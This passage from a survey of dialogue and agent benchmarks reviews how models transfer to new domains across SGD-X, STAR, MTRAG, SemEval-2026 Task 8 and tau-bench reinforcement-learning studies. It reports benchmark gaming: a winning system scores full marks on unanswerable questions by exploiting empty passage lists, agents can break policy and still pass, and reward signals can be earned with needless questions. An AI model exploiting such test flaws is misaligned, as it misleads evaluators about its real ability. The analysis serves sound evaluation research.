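A model that understands a description should also handle a paraphrase of it. *SGD-X* (Lee, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) tested this by using crowd workers to write five new versions of every schema. The conversations and correct answers stay the same, but "whether the hotel has internet" might become "Wi-Fi available at the property". The versions are numbered from 1, the closest to the original wording, to 5, the furthest. Two of the best trackers of the time did not generalise well across them.

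D3ST had the same problem, as these joint goal accuracies show:

| Model | Original | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3ST Large | 80.0 | 79.9 | 79.4 | 76.5 | 71.9 | 69.1 |
| D3ST XXL | 86.4 | 85.5 | 85.1 | 73.9 | 75.5 | 68.9 |

The larger model was 6.4 points ahead with the original wording but had lost its lead by version 5, where it scored 68.9%, about the same as the 68.1% for the model trained on scrambled names. Its success on new services must have depended partly on descriptions written in a familiar style. Some of the new descriptions may also have been vaguer than the originals, in which case even a model that understood them perfectly would have lost some accuracy.

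Lee and colleagues also measured schema sensitivity. For each turn, they divided the variation in a model's accuracy across the versions by its average accuracy, and averaged the results over all turns. The score is 0 if a model gives the same answers whatever the wording. The two D3ST models scored 0.26 and 0.27, so the larger one was no more consistent. Training on several wordings of each schema can help, but Coca, Tseng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Grounding Description-Driven Dialogue State Trackers with Knowledge-Seeking Turns* that such rewordings can be costly or hard to control. They got large improvements by adding relevant turns from the dialogues to the schema instead.

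*SAGE* (2026) used SGD-X to test automatic judges of dialogue systems and found that reworded schemas still lowered their scores. The F1 score of its own judge fell from 0.864 with the original schemas to 0.628 with the reworded ones, and that of G-Eval, which uses a language model as the judge, fell from 0.784 to 0.498. Nearly all of the *SAGE* judge's loss came from the part that compares the meanings of texts. The part that applies fixed rules to each slot, whatever its name, remained stable.

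### Moving to another dataset

All the services in SGD come from one project, so a test on its new services keeps the same dataset style and labelling rules. Zhao and colleagues changed both by training their largest model on SGD and testing it on MultiWOZ. It scored 28.9%, compared with 75.9% for the same model trained on MultiWOZ, a transfer ratio of 0.38. When trained on MultiWOZ and tested on SGD, the model scored 23.1%, compared with 86.4% when trained on SGD, a ratio of 0.27.

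The two datasets cover many of the same subjects, including hotels and restaurants, but the model trained on SGD did far worse on MultiWOZ than on SGD's new services, where it scored 83.3%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how the datasets define their schemas and to knowledge that a schema does not contain.

Labelling conventions are one example of such knowledge. When the researchers left the train domain out of training on MultiWOZ, D3ST sometimes added "train station" to the name of a place. The addition was correct but did not match the labels, so they ignored the extra words when scoring. Wu and colleagues found that MultiWOZ annotators had usually failed to label the type of hotel, so a tracker that recorded it correctly was marked wrong for the whole turn. The largest D3ST model scored 57.8% on MultiWOZ 2.1 but 75.9% on version 2.4, which has corrected labels.

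D3ST dates from 2022, and the best models of 2026 would probably understand unfamiliar descriptions better. They would still have to guess a dataset's labelling conventions unless the descriptions stated them or the developer added examples. A model that understands the user may therefore still score low on a new dataset because it follows different conventions.

### Supplying the rules of the conversation

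A tracker only records what the user wants. A complete system also needs a dialogue policy, the rules that determine what it does next. A bank's system, for example, might have to ask for an account number and a PIN before it reveals a balance, a rule that a model can't learn from restaurant bookings.

*STAR* (Mosig, Mehri and Kober, 2020) adds the system's policy to the schema. Its 5,820 dialogues cover 24 tasks in 13 domains, from booking a doctor's appointment to retrieving a spaceship's access codes. Crowd workers played both the user and the system, and those playing the system followed a flow chart for each task. Giving a model the flow chart raised its F1 score for predicting the system's next action in new domains only from 34.8 to 37.2.

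Mehri and Eskenazi (2021), in *Schema-Guided Paradigm for Zero-Shot Dialog*, found that the flow charts were partly to blame. They consisted mostly of the system's own actions, so the model tended to choose the next step whatever the user had written. Mehri and Eskenazi added typical user messages, such as "I don't know my account number", and built a model that compares the conversation with each of these messages and the system message before it. The model gives each point i in the chart a probability pᵢ of being the current one. Every point leads to one system action, so the probability of an action a is:

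P(a) = sum of pᵢ over all points i that lead to a

If two points in the chart lead to asking for the user's date of birth, and their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2, that action has a probability of 0.7. The model can choose an action absent from its training data because the action comes from the chart.

The table gives F1 scores on a corrected version of the data:

| Model | Tasks in training | New task | New domain |
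|---|---|---|---|
| No flow chart | 73.8 | 31.2 | 31.8 |
| Original flow-chart model | 71.6 | 28.1 | 29.7 |
| Mehri and Eskenazi's model | 70.4 | 53.3 | 55.7 |

For new domains, the transfer ratio is roughly 0.79 for Mehri and Eskenazi's model and 0.43 for the model without a flow chart. Much of the gain comes from the better charts, since their model scored only 41.8 on new domains when it used the old charts. Their model also did slightly better on new domains than on new tasks, even though in the new-task test it could have trained on another task from the same domain. As in SGD, training on the same domain did not seem to help much.

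These results cover only conversations in which the user cooperated. Someone who knows the task also still has to write its flow chart. Each chart took Mehri 15 to 45 minutes, far less than collecting and labelling hundreds of conversations would take.

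## How do benchmarks test grounded answers in several domains?

A schema or flow chart lets a model handle a service missing from its training data by putting the details in its input. Documents can do the same for facts. To answer a question about a bank's overdraft rules, a system can find the right page, pick out the relevant part, and write a reply that the page supports, even if its language model never learned the rules. These skills should be much the same for banking as for travel, so grounding answers in documents ought to make it easier to move to a new domain.

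The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds passages and a language model writes a reply based on them. Some knowledge of the domain still helps with the search, because a customer who asks about "going overdrawn" may need a page that mentions only "insufficient funds".

### Earlier tests with held-out domains

Reddy, Chen and Manning released CoQA in 2018. It contains questions about short passages from seven domains, two of which appear only in the test. The training passages come from children's stories, literature, school exams, news and Wikipedia, and the test adds science articles and Reddit stories. One of their models scored about 67 on word-overlap F1 in the five familiar domains and 60 in the two new ones. People scored about 89 and 87, so the new passages may have been slightly harder, but this probably explains only a small part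 of the model's seven-point drop.

DoQA, which Campos, Otegi and colleagues released in 2020, has 2,437 conversations based on Stack Exchange threads. Models train on cooking and are tested on cooking, travel and films. All three subjects share a platform and collection method, so DoQA comes close to changing only the subject, which the experiments with Ubuntu chat and MSDialog could not do. Campos and colleagues fine-tuned a model on cooking after it had been trained on questions about Wikipedia. They concluded that this was enough to build good systems for other subjects without training data from those subjects.

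MultiDoc2Dial, from 2021, has about 4,800 conversations grounded in web pages from four US public services: social security, veterans' benefits, driver licensing and student aid. In its domain-adaptation setting, models train on some of these services and are tested on another. A 2022 competition added a test on COVID-19 information, which was absent from the training conversations. The best F1 score was 52.1 on the training domains and 34.7 on COVID-19. This gap is only a source drop, because nobody trained a model on COVID-19 conversations for comparison.

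### How annotators built MTRAG

Most earlier datasets used documents retrieved either only once, at the start of a conversation, or after the conversation was complete. For *MTRAG*, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) wanted each search to influence what people asked next, so they paid skilled annotators to talk to a working RAG system and correct it as they went.

The conversations draw on four document collections:

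| Collection | Contents | Passages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAPNQ | Wikipedia articles | 183,408 | 29 |
| FiQA | Forum posts about personal finance | 61,022 | 27 |
| Govt | US government web pages | 49,607 | 28 |
| Cloud | Technical documentation for a cloud service | 72,442 | 26 |

Each conversation began with a prepared question. The search model Elser retrieved passages, and the language model Mixtral 8x7B drafted a reply. The annotator then removed irrelevant passages, searched for better ones, and corrected the reply before asking the next question. The instructions encouraged annotators to ask questions that needed new passages, and some that the documents could not answer. Reviewers rejected 16 of the 126 conversations, and the remaining 110 averaged 7.7 questions each.

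Each question and the conversation before it formed one test case, or task, for a total of 842 tasks. Annotators had edited Mixtral's draft replies in 92% of the turns.

Katsis and colleagues also tried a cheaper approach, using a larger Mixtral model, 8x22B, to write 200 conversations about the same documents. All five models they compared gave more faithful answers in these generated conversations than in the human ones. Mixtral 8x22B's score rose the most, from 0.61 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, possibly because it handles questions in its own style better. The other models gained between 0.07 and 0.10. Generating conversations could make it cheap to add new domains to a benchmark, but the scores might then partly depend on which model wrote the questions.

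### What MTRAG scores

The search test uses the 777 tasks whose questions the documents can answer at least in part. Recall in the top five is the share of relevant passages that appear among the first five results. A second measure, nDCG@5, also takes account of their order:

nDCG@5 = (sum of relᵢ / log₂(i + 1) for ranks 1 to 5) / (the same sum for a perfect ranking)

Here relᵢ is 1 if the passage at rank i is relevant and 0 otherwise. If only one passage is relevant and it comes third, the score is 1 / log₂4 = 0.5.

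Replies receive three scores, each from 0 to 1:

- The overlap score combines automatic comparisons of the reply's wording and meaning with the annotator's answer and the passages.
- The judge score is the median rating from four language models, which compare the reply with the annotator's answer.
- The faithfulness score comes from a language model that checks whether the passages support the reply.

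Another language model first checks whether the reply declines to answer. If the documents don't contain the answer, a reply that declines scores 1 on every measure and a reply that answers scores 0. A reply that declines to answer a question the documents do cover scores 0.

One conversation in MTRAG shows why faithfulness needs its own score. A user asks how many films Doctor Strange appears in, and the passages describe his films up to 2019. GPT-4o's list also includes *Doctor Strange in the Multiverse of Madness*, a real film that none of the passages mention. The model was drawing on its own knowledge, and doing the same in a less famous domain could produce false answers. The annotator's answer also contains a mistake, listing *The Amazing Spider-Man* as one of his films when the passage is about the comic.

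### Scores by domain in MTRAG

The table shows how well Elser found passages after a language model had rewritten each question to make sense on its own. It also shows GPT-4o's scores when it received the correct passages.

| Collection | Search: recall in top five | Search: nDCG@5 | Reply: overlap | Reply: judge | Reply: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAPNQ | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
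| FiQA | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Govt | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Cloud | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Which domain is hardest depends on the measure. Elser did worst on cloud documentation, but GPT-4o gave its most faithful replies on that subject. All nine language models in the study had their lowest overlap scores on finance. Katsis and colleagues suspect this is because the finance posts are short, informal and often subjective. GPT-4o's judge score was only slightly lower on finance than on Wikipedia, so the difference in overlap may reflect wording more than answer quality.

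Elser's recall varied much more within conversations than between domains. It was 0.89 for first questions and 0.47 for later ones, a gap of 0.42, compared with 0.09 between the best and worst domains. First questions may have been easier to search for, because annotators wrote some of them from chosen documents. Unanswerable questions were also harder than any domain. GPT-4o's overlap score was 0.48 on answerable questions but 0.20 on unanswerable ones, because it declined to answer only about a fifth of the unanswerable ones.

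### Two new domains in MTRAG-UN

MTRAG-UN, the 2026 successor to MTRAG, has 666 tasks and adds banking and telecoms to the original four domains. Rosenthal and colleagues took each task's question from a different new conversation and favoured difficult questions. Only 8% of the tasks use the first question in a conversation. Among the questions used to test search, 45.7% make no sense without the earlier conversation, compared with 17.7% in MTRAG.

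Some questions are underspecified, such as one about a fast food chain that the user does not name. The model is supposed to ask for the missing detail or set out the options. Models did poorly on these questions because they tended to guess what the user meant and answer. Newer models, especially DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, were better at recognising unanswerable questions.

Search worked less well on banking and telecoms. But when the language models received relevant passages directly, their overlap scores on these two new domains were similar to each other and tended to be higher than the average for the four older domains, though low finance scores pulled that average down. Finding the right page among many similar ones was much harder than using it. This fits the idea that skill at answering from a document carries over well to new domains.

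It is only weak support, however. Banking and telecoms were new to the benchmark, but Rosenthal and colleagues collected the documents from companies' websites, and the models' pre-training data may have included the same pages or very similar ones.

Search failures still reduce the quality of replies. The best model overall, gpt-oss-120b, had a judge score of 0.76 when given relevant passages and 0.65 when given the top five passages that Elser found.

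### The SemEval-2026 competition

SemEval is an annual series of competitions in language processing. In *MTRAGEval*, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues proposed Task 8 of the 2026 series and promised a test based on "new unseen conversations". Teams could use all of MTRAG for development. The task had separate contests for finding passages, answering from supplied passages, and doing both.

The second contest used new conversations in familiar domains. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) lists 507 test tasks: 157 about government, 142 about Wikipedia articles, 131 about cloud documentation and 77 about finance. All four collections were in the released data. Teams also knew which collection each question belonged to, according to *MTRAGEval*, IBM's web page for the competition.

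The test set seems to have come from MTRAG-UN, which *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Meng and Ilvovsky, 2026) cites as its source. If the organisers used every task from the four older domains, the remaining 159 tasks in MTRAG-UN must be about banking and telecoms. A contest on those tasks would have shown how systems developed on four domains performed on two others.

The best systems beat the organisers' baselines. In the search contest, Athanasiou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, reached an nDCG@5 of 0.5776, compared with 0.4795 for the strongest baseline. They rewrote each question in five ways, searched with Elser and merged the results. Meng and Ilvovsky think Elser may have helped because annotators had used it to build MTRAG.

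Bondarenko and colleagues won the contest on answering from supplied passages. Their system generated a reply with each of seven language models, then used GPT-4o-mini to select the one that the passages supported best. The official score was the harmonic mean of the three reply scores, so one low score reduces it sharply. The team scored 0.7827, compared with 0.6390 for the best baseline, gpt-oss-120b.

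But Bondarenko and colleagues point out that all 97 unanswerable questions in this test came with an empty list of passages. A program could get full marks on these questions, 19% of the test, without reading anything, by declining to answer whenever the list was empty, as the winning system did.

The team argues that the shortcut does not explain its success, because the combined system also beat the best single model on answerable questions, though only by 0.785 to 0.782. On the whole test, the team's own judge gave the combined system 0.82 and the best single model 0.75. Most of this larger gap probably came from the rule for empty lists. The rule would work equally well in any domain whose test had the same flaw, but a real search usually returns something, even when nothing relevant exists.

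In the contest that required systems to both find passages and answer from them, the best score was only 0.586. Searching for passages is harder than being given the right ones, but systems also lost a clue, since an empty passage list no longer signalled that a question couldn't be answered. Athanasiou and colleagues found that deciding whether a question could be answered limited their complete system more than finding the passages did.

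### Is finance a hard domain?

The runner-up in the search contest was a system by Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues (2026), in *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8*. It rewrote each question with GPT-4.1, searched with a model called LION-SP, and reordered the results first with a model called Qwen3-Reranker and then with GPT-4.1 again. The table compares its nDCG@5 in each domain with Elser's on MTRAG:

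| Collection | Elser on MTRAG | Lupart and colleagues on the SemEval test |
|---|---|---|
| CLAPNQ | 0.53 | 0.645 |
| Govt | 0.51 | 0.587 |
| Cloud | 0.43 | 0.552 |
| FiQA | 0.46 | 0.330 |

Finance was slightly easier than cloud documentation for Elser in 2025, but it was by far the hardest domain for Lupart and colleagues' system in 2026. The document collections were the same, but the questions and search methods had changed. Meng and Ilvovsky's system, which used different search models, also missed relevant passages most often on finance and cloud documentation. The new finance questions were therefore probably harder, though the choice of search model may also have mattered. A domain's score depends on the questions in the test as well as the subject.

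### Variation between domains is not transfer

The drop from 0.645 on Wikipedia to 0.330 on finance does not necessarily show a failure to generalise. LION-SP was zero-shot on all four collections in a narrow sense, because its search training came only from MS MARCO, the collection of web searches. But it was built on a general-purpose language model, and GPT-4.1 had been trained on a great deal of undisclosed text, so nobody can say which of the four subjects was least familiar to the whole system.

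Even with a known training set, the low finance score would have several possible explanations. The questions might be difficult for any system. Several forum posts might answer the same question but only some be marked as relevant, so the system would lose marks for good results. Or the system might lack something it could have learned from finance data. Testing a similar system trained on finance questions would help distinguish these explanations. A score of 0.35 on the same test would give a transfer ratio of 0.94 and little evidence of a transfer problem, while a score of 0.60 would give a ratio of 0.55.

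The published results for MTRAG, MTRAG-UN and the SemEval task do not include this comparison. CoQA and DoQA are smaller or simpler tests, but they specify which domains a model should train on. MTRAG has more realistic conversations but does not restrict what a model is trained on.

The benchmark can also become training data. In *A benchmark for evaluating conversational RAG*, IBM Research announced plans to use MTRAG in training a future version of its Granite models. Rosenthal and colleagues later tested two Granite 4 models on MTRAG-UN. If those models were trained on MTRAG, the four older domains were in-domain for them, while banking and telecoms were new. For most of the other models, too, we can't determine from the scores alone which domains were new.

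These benchmarks can still show whether a technique works in more than one domain. Rewriting questions raised Elser's recall in the top five results from 0.44 to 0.50 on finance, from 0.50 to 0.56 on government pages and from 0.53 to 0.56 on Wikipedia, but lowered it from 0.48 to 0.47 on cloud documentation. The search model and test questions were the same with and without rewriting, so neither explains the change. A company with its own technical documentation would have reason to test rewriting before adopting it.

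The banking and telecoms conversations could also support a more direct test of transfer. Several SemEval teams chose their settings or example conversations using only the four released domains. Meng and Ilvovsky, for example, tuned how much weight to give two different relevance scores. Running these systems unchanged on banking and telecoms would show whether such choices work there too. A second version of each system, tuned on separate banking and telecoms conversations, would provide the score needed for a transfer ratio. The language models in both versions could still have been trained on the companies' pages, so the ratio would measure how well the tuning transferred, but not how well the models would do on a subject absent from their training data.

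## Do agents trained in a few customer-service domains succeed in new ones?

The MTRAG benchmarks don't restrict what a model trains on, so their scores can't show how well it transfers to new domains. But researchers who train customer-service agents often state which domains they used. These agents are language models that can use software tools to take actions, such as looking up an order or cancelling a flight. Most of this research uses the τ (tau) family of benchmarks from the company Sierra.

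### How a τ-bench task works

Each domain in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has a policy document containing the company's rules, a database, and tools for reading and changing it. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The agent has the policy and the tools but can't see those instructions, so it has to find out what the customer wants by talking to them.

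In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. She prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. To complete the task correctly, the agent must process the return of the bottle and include the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages.

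At the end, a program checks that the database matches the one correct final state and that the agent gave the customer any required information. The agent can word its replies freely and look things up in any order. It can also break a rule and still pass, for example if it returns the bottle without first asking the customer to confirm.

The simulated customer's wording varies, so an agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If it succeeds in c out of n attempts, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of all the attempts:

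pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent solves a task in six of eight attempts, its pass^1 is 0.75, but its pass^4, the estimated chance that four attempts all succeed, is 15/70, or 0.21. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. Unless stated otherwise, the success rates below are for single attempts.

### How the four domains differ

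| Domain | Tasks | Where the agent finds the rules | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 115 | In its instructions | Answer questions and approve changes |
| Airline | 50 | In its instructions | Answer questions and approve changes |
| Telecom | 114 | In its instructions | Also operate a phone, using 30 tools |
| Banking | 97 | In a collection of 698 documents | Also use some tools, if the agent finds them first |

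The retail and airline domains have the same structure. Customers want to change an order or a booking, and only the agent can do it. The airline rules are more complicated. For example, the baggage allowance depends on both the customer's membership level and the cabin.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer can act as well as the agent. The customer's phone isn't working properly, and the agent can't access most of the phone's settings, so it has to tell the customer what to try, such as turning off airplane mode, and ask what happened. The researchers wrote 15 groups of faults, combined them into 2,285 tasks and selected 114 for the benchmark. GPT-4.1 solved 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks, but only 34% of the telecom tasks.

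Barres and colleagues then removed the customer and let the agent control the phone itself. Success rose by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for another OpenAI model, o4-mini. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from having to guide the customer, which retail and airline tasks barely test.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced the banking domain. Unlike in earlier domains, the agent has to search the bank's documents for its rules. It also has to search them for the names of 51 of its tools, which it can't use until it knows what they are called.

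### Reinforcement learning from task success

Because a program can score every attempt, researchers can also use these tasks for training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times with a simulated customer instead of copying example conversations. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

The studies below mostly use a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Each attempt receives a reward r of 1 for success or 0 for failure, which the method compares with the other attempts at that task:

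A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has a value A of about 1.73, and each failure about −0.58. Every word the agent wrote in an attempt gets the same value, so training on a successful attempt reinforces the agent's mistakes along with its good decisions. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

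### MUA-RL gained little in telecom

*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 in two stages. The first stage fine-tuned each model on about 2,000 artificial conversations from nine scenarios to teach it basic tool use. The second trained it with reinforcement learning on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o playing the customer.

Yao and colleagues list the same numbers of retail and airline tasks for the whole benchmark, so the models almost certainly trained on the tasks that the team later used to test them. The second version of the benchmark, τ²-bench, changed the tools, policies and scoring but kept both domains, so telecom is the only unseen τ domain in this study.

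The table shows the percentage of τ²-bench tasks solved by each model before training, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning:

| Model size | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 41.0 → 31.4 → 49.8 | 12.5 → 16.0 → 19.0 | 19.1 → 9.0 → 21.8 |
| 14 billion | 43.1 → 53.7 → 66.0 | 14.8 → 24.0 → 38.0 | 29.9 → 23.5 → 33.4 |
| 32 billion | 50.2 → 58.2 → 67.3 | 23.5 → 31.1 → 45.4 | 24.8 → 19.3 → 28.3 |

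The 14-billion-parameter model gained about 23 points in both retail and airline but only 3.5 in telecom. The other two sizes show the same pattern, with telecom gains of 2.7 and 3.5 points. We can't calculate a transfer ratio, because the team trained no model on telecom for comparison.

Success rates may understate how much training carried over to telecom, because a task counts as solved only when every check passes. The 32-billion-parameter model passed an average of 45.1% of a task's checks after training, up from 23.7%, but it still usually failed to fix the phone.

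Fine-tuning on artificial conversations lowered the telecom score at every model size. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also trained the largest model with reinforcement learning alone, and it scored 28.1% on telecom, almost the same as the 28.3% it scored with both stages. On a separate unfamiliar test of multi-turn tool use, however, fine-tuning alone raised the score to 26%, while reinforcement learning alone left it at about 19%.

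### Giving credit for the customer's reactions

In August 2026, a different team reported much better transfer to telecom. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on 1,580 conversations published by the MUA-RL team, then trained them with reinforcement learning on airline and retail tasks only.

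They compared ordinary GRPO, which uses only the final outcome, with a method they call feedback-aware credit assignment, or FACA. FACA also uses the customer's next message as evidence about what the agent has just done:

1. A program divides each conversation into segments. A segment is everything the agent writes and does between two customer messages.
2. The model playing the customer writes each message together with a private label for its purpose. The agent sees only the message.
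3. A program converts the label to a score. Confirming, supplying a requested detail or ending a successful conversation scores 1. Asking for clarification, challenging a proposal or changing one's mind scores −1. A vague message scores 0.
4. The program compares each score with those at the same position in other attempts at the task, using the same formula as for final rewards.
5. It adds half of the result to the value for the final outcome.

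The value for a segment is therefore:

A = A(outcome) + 0.5 × A(reaction)

Suppose that two of eight attempts succeed, as before, and that the agent's second segment draws a positive reaction in six attempts and a request for clarification in two. Each positive reaction has a value of 0.58, and each request for clarification has a value of −1.73. If the segment confused the customer in one of the successful attempts, it gets 1.73 − 0.87 ≈ 0.87, about half of what it would get from the outcome alone. The agent still learns from that success, but it learns less from the segment that confused the customer.

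With FACA, the model can also learn from a group of attempts at a task that all have the same outcome, whereas it learns nothing from such a group when trained on outcomes alone. These groups made up 31% of the total during training of the 14-billion-parameter model and 39% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Results in the unseen domains

The table shows success rates in percent for the 14-billion-parameter model. The scores for the two reinforcement-learning methods are averages over three training runs. The τ³ tests are a later version of the benchmark that includes banking.

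| Training | Airline (τ²) | Retail (τ²) | Telecom (τ²) | Telecom (τ³) | Banking (τ³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 49.1 | 2.6 | 23.7 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 30.0 | 47.4 | 1.8 | 16.7 | 4.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then outcome rewards | 34.0 | 69.0 | 26.3 | 50.6 | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then FACA | 38.0 | 62.3 | 83.6 | 82.7 | 7.2 |

After FACA, the model solved a larger share of tasks in telecom than in either domain it had trained on. The 8-billion-parameter model improved less. FACA raised its τ² telecom score from 4.4% to 41.2%, while training with outcome rewards raised it to 30.7%. Its banking score stayed at about 3% throughout.

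The untrained model's 2.6% is a doubtful baseline. *MUA-RL* measured 29.9% for the same model on τ² telecom, higher than the 26.3% it reached here after training with outcome rewards. The untrained model also scored 23.7% on τ³ telecom. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), a newer release of the benchmark corrected more than 75 airline and retail tasks but kept the original telecom domain. If τ³ uses that release, differences in test setup probably explain most of the gap.

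This uncertainty is more about how large the improvement was than whether there was one. FACA gained 81 points on τ² telecom and 59 on τ³. Even against the MUA-RL team's measurement, the gain would be about 54 points, though the two teams' tests may not be comparable. It is much harder to tell how much outcome rewards alone helped. They added 24 to 27 points in this study but only 3.5 in MUA-RL, even though both used the same base model and a similar method.

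### Had the models already seen telecom?

Earlier training on telecom conversations could also explain the gains, since both teams fine-tuned their models before reinforcement learning. The sample conversations in the MUA-RL paper are about university course registration and an anime database. Zhao, Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in telecom scores to how much the domains differ from the fine-tuning data, which implies that telecom was not one of the nine scenarios.

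The scores also support this conclusion. Fine-tuning lowered telecom performance in all three MUA-RL models, and it lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score on both telecom tests in the FACA study. Training on telecom conversations should have raised these scores. Zhao, Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned the FACA and outcome-only models on the same data, so that data can't by itself explain the difference between them. Qwen3's pre-training data probably included ordinary advice about fixing phones, so the model had probably seen telecom material before, even if the agents' later training included none.

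### Why telecom improved so much

Much of the gain seems to come from handing control to the customer at the right time. In one run on τ² telecom, the FACA model solved 73 tasks that the outcome-only model failed, and failed only seven that the outcome-only model solved. In 68 of those 73 tasks, the outcome-only model made so many errors that the test stopped.

Zhao, Wen and colleagues describe one of these tasks, in which the customer had to change four phone settings and then run a speed test. Both models first tried to use the phone's tools themselves, which the system rejected. The FACA model made this mistake twice before guiding the customer through the remaining steps. The outcome-only model also got the customer to change all four settings, but then tried to run the speed test itself. This was its fifth rejected call, which ended its attempt at the task.

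A model that learns to stop doing this could suddenly pass many telecom tasks, because they combine a limited set of faults and most of the fixes require the customer to act. That would explain why one change in training improved results so much in a single domain. Even within telecom, FACA did not help with every type of task. In the corresponding run on τ³, it solved 42 of 49 picture-message tasks, compared with 12 for outcome rewards, but only 20 of 29 loss-of-service tasks, compared with 24.

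Zhao, Wen and colleagues suggest that telecom benefits because the customer's next message often reveals whether an instruction worked. But both models trained only on retail and airline conversations, so FACA never learned from telecom customers' reactions. More likely, FACA taught the model to ask for information clearly and respond to the answers. This helps a great deal in telecom, where the customer has to carry out instructions, but only a little in retail and airline, where the agent does all the work.

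Smaller experiments support the idea that the content of the reactions matters. With the 8-billion-parameter model, FACA averaged 47.4% on the two telecom tests, compared with 30.3% for outcome rewards. The average fell to 29.4% when the researchers assigned each reaction to the wrong segment, and to 26.3% when they used random positive and negative scores. Each figure comes from only one training run, but the drops are large.

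The team also tested FACA on two quite different benchmarks. In PARE-Bench, an assistant has to notice what a phone user needs and offer help without being asked. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with FACA solved 13.3% of these tasks, compared with 10.5% for one trained with outcome rewards. FACA also did better overall on Co-Gym, in which a person and an agent work on shared documents, although it completed slightly fewer travel plans. The comparison leaves out the untrained models, so it shows that FACA transferred better than outcome rewards but not whether either training method helped.

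FACA's labels are also imperfect evidence of good work. A customer may challenge a refusal that was correct under the policy, and an agent can earn credit by asking for details it doesn't need. All the labels came from a single simulator, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Real customers don't label their messages, so a company that wanted to train on real conversations would need to infer the labels from the text.

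### Why banking stayed hard

The untrained model solved three of the 97 banking tasks (3.1%). Shi and colleagues found that agents with no access to the bank's documents still passed about 2%, because two tasks only check that the agent doesn't invent an answer. FACA raised the 14-billion-parameter model's total to between six and eight tasks, depending on the training run, so what it learned in airline and retail was rarely enough to solve a banking task.

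Training in those two domains gave the model no practice at searching for rules, because its instructions already contained the whole policy. Bank customers also give the agent less informative feedback. Someone with a faulty phone can report that their internet is still slow, but a bank customer may not know whether the agent has applied the right rule to their account.

Much stronger models also struggle with banking. The best result in *τ-Knowledge* was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2 searching the documents with command-line tools. When Shi and colleagues gave each model exactly the documents it needed, so that it didn't have to search, the average score across their six model settings rose from 19.2% to 32.2%. Search therefore accounts for part of the difficulty, but even without it the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored only 39.7%.

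An average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls, and one requires 33 calls. The agent has to combine rules from different documents and apply them in the right order. Shi and colleagues used language models to sort the failures across all their tests, including those with search, and describe four common types:

- In about 14.5%, the agent misjudged how products affect one another. For example, it recommended a savings account that pays extra interest to customers with a certain credit card, when another account paid more without the card.
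- In about 5%, it did things in the wrong order. The bank automatically refuses a higher credit limit while a dispute is open, but agents often handled the customer's requests in the order they came.
- In about 4%, it believed the customer without checking. One customer says that the bank has approved several disputes, and many agents paid out although the system still showed a dispute under review.
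- In about 23%, it searched inefficiently or made an unfounded assumption. When a customer asked which account had the best referral bonus, many agents considered only credit cards.

In MTRAG-UN, by contrast, models answered banking questions fairly well when they had the right passages. A question about a fee may need only one or two passages, while changing an account correctly can depend on many rules. Answering questions well from passages in a new domain is therefore weak evidence that an agent can act safely there.

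Agents can also learn about a new domain after deployment. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave agents a store of written lessons that they could search during later conversations. The agents attempted each banking task four times. After a failure, they received the correct sequence of actions and wrote down a lesson. Claude Sonnet 5's average success rate was 39.7% with the stored lessons and 24.8% without them.

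However, the lessons came from earlier attempts at the same tasks, so this doesn't show transfer to new ones. Tablan and colleagues also tested weaker feedback with another model, Mistral Large, telling it only whether each attempt had succeeded. Its success rate was 1.6 times as high as without memory, compared with 2.6 times with full corrections.

### Transfer from one shop to another

Moving an agent from one shop to another should be easier than moving it from shopping to banking. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 tasks in a simulated online shop for computer parts. Experts wrote criteria for each task, and a language model judged how many of them the agent's final response met. The reward was the share of criteria met.

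| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks in the same shop | 25.4 | 36.8 |
| τ² retail | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Toolathlon | 18.8 | 25.6 |

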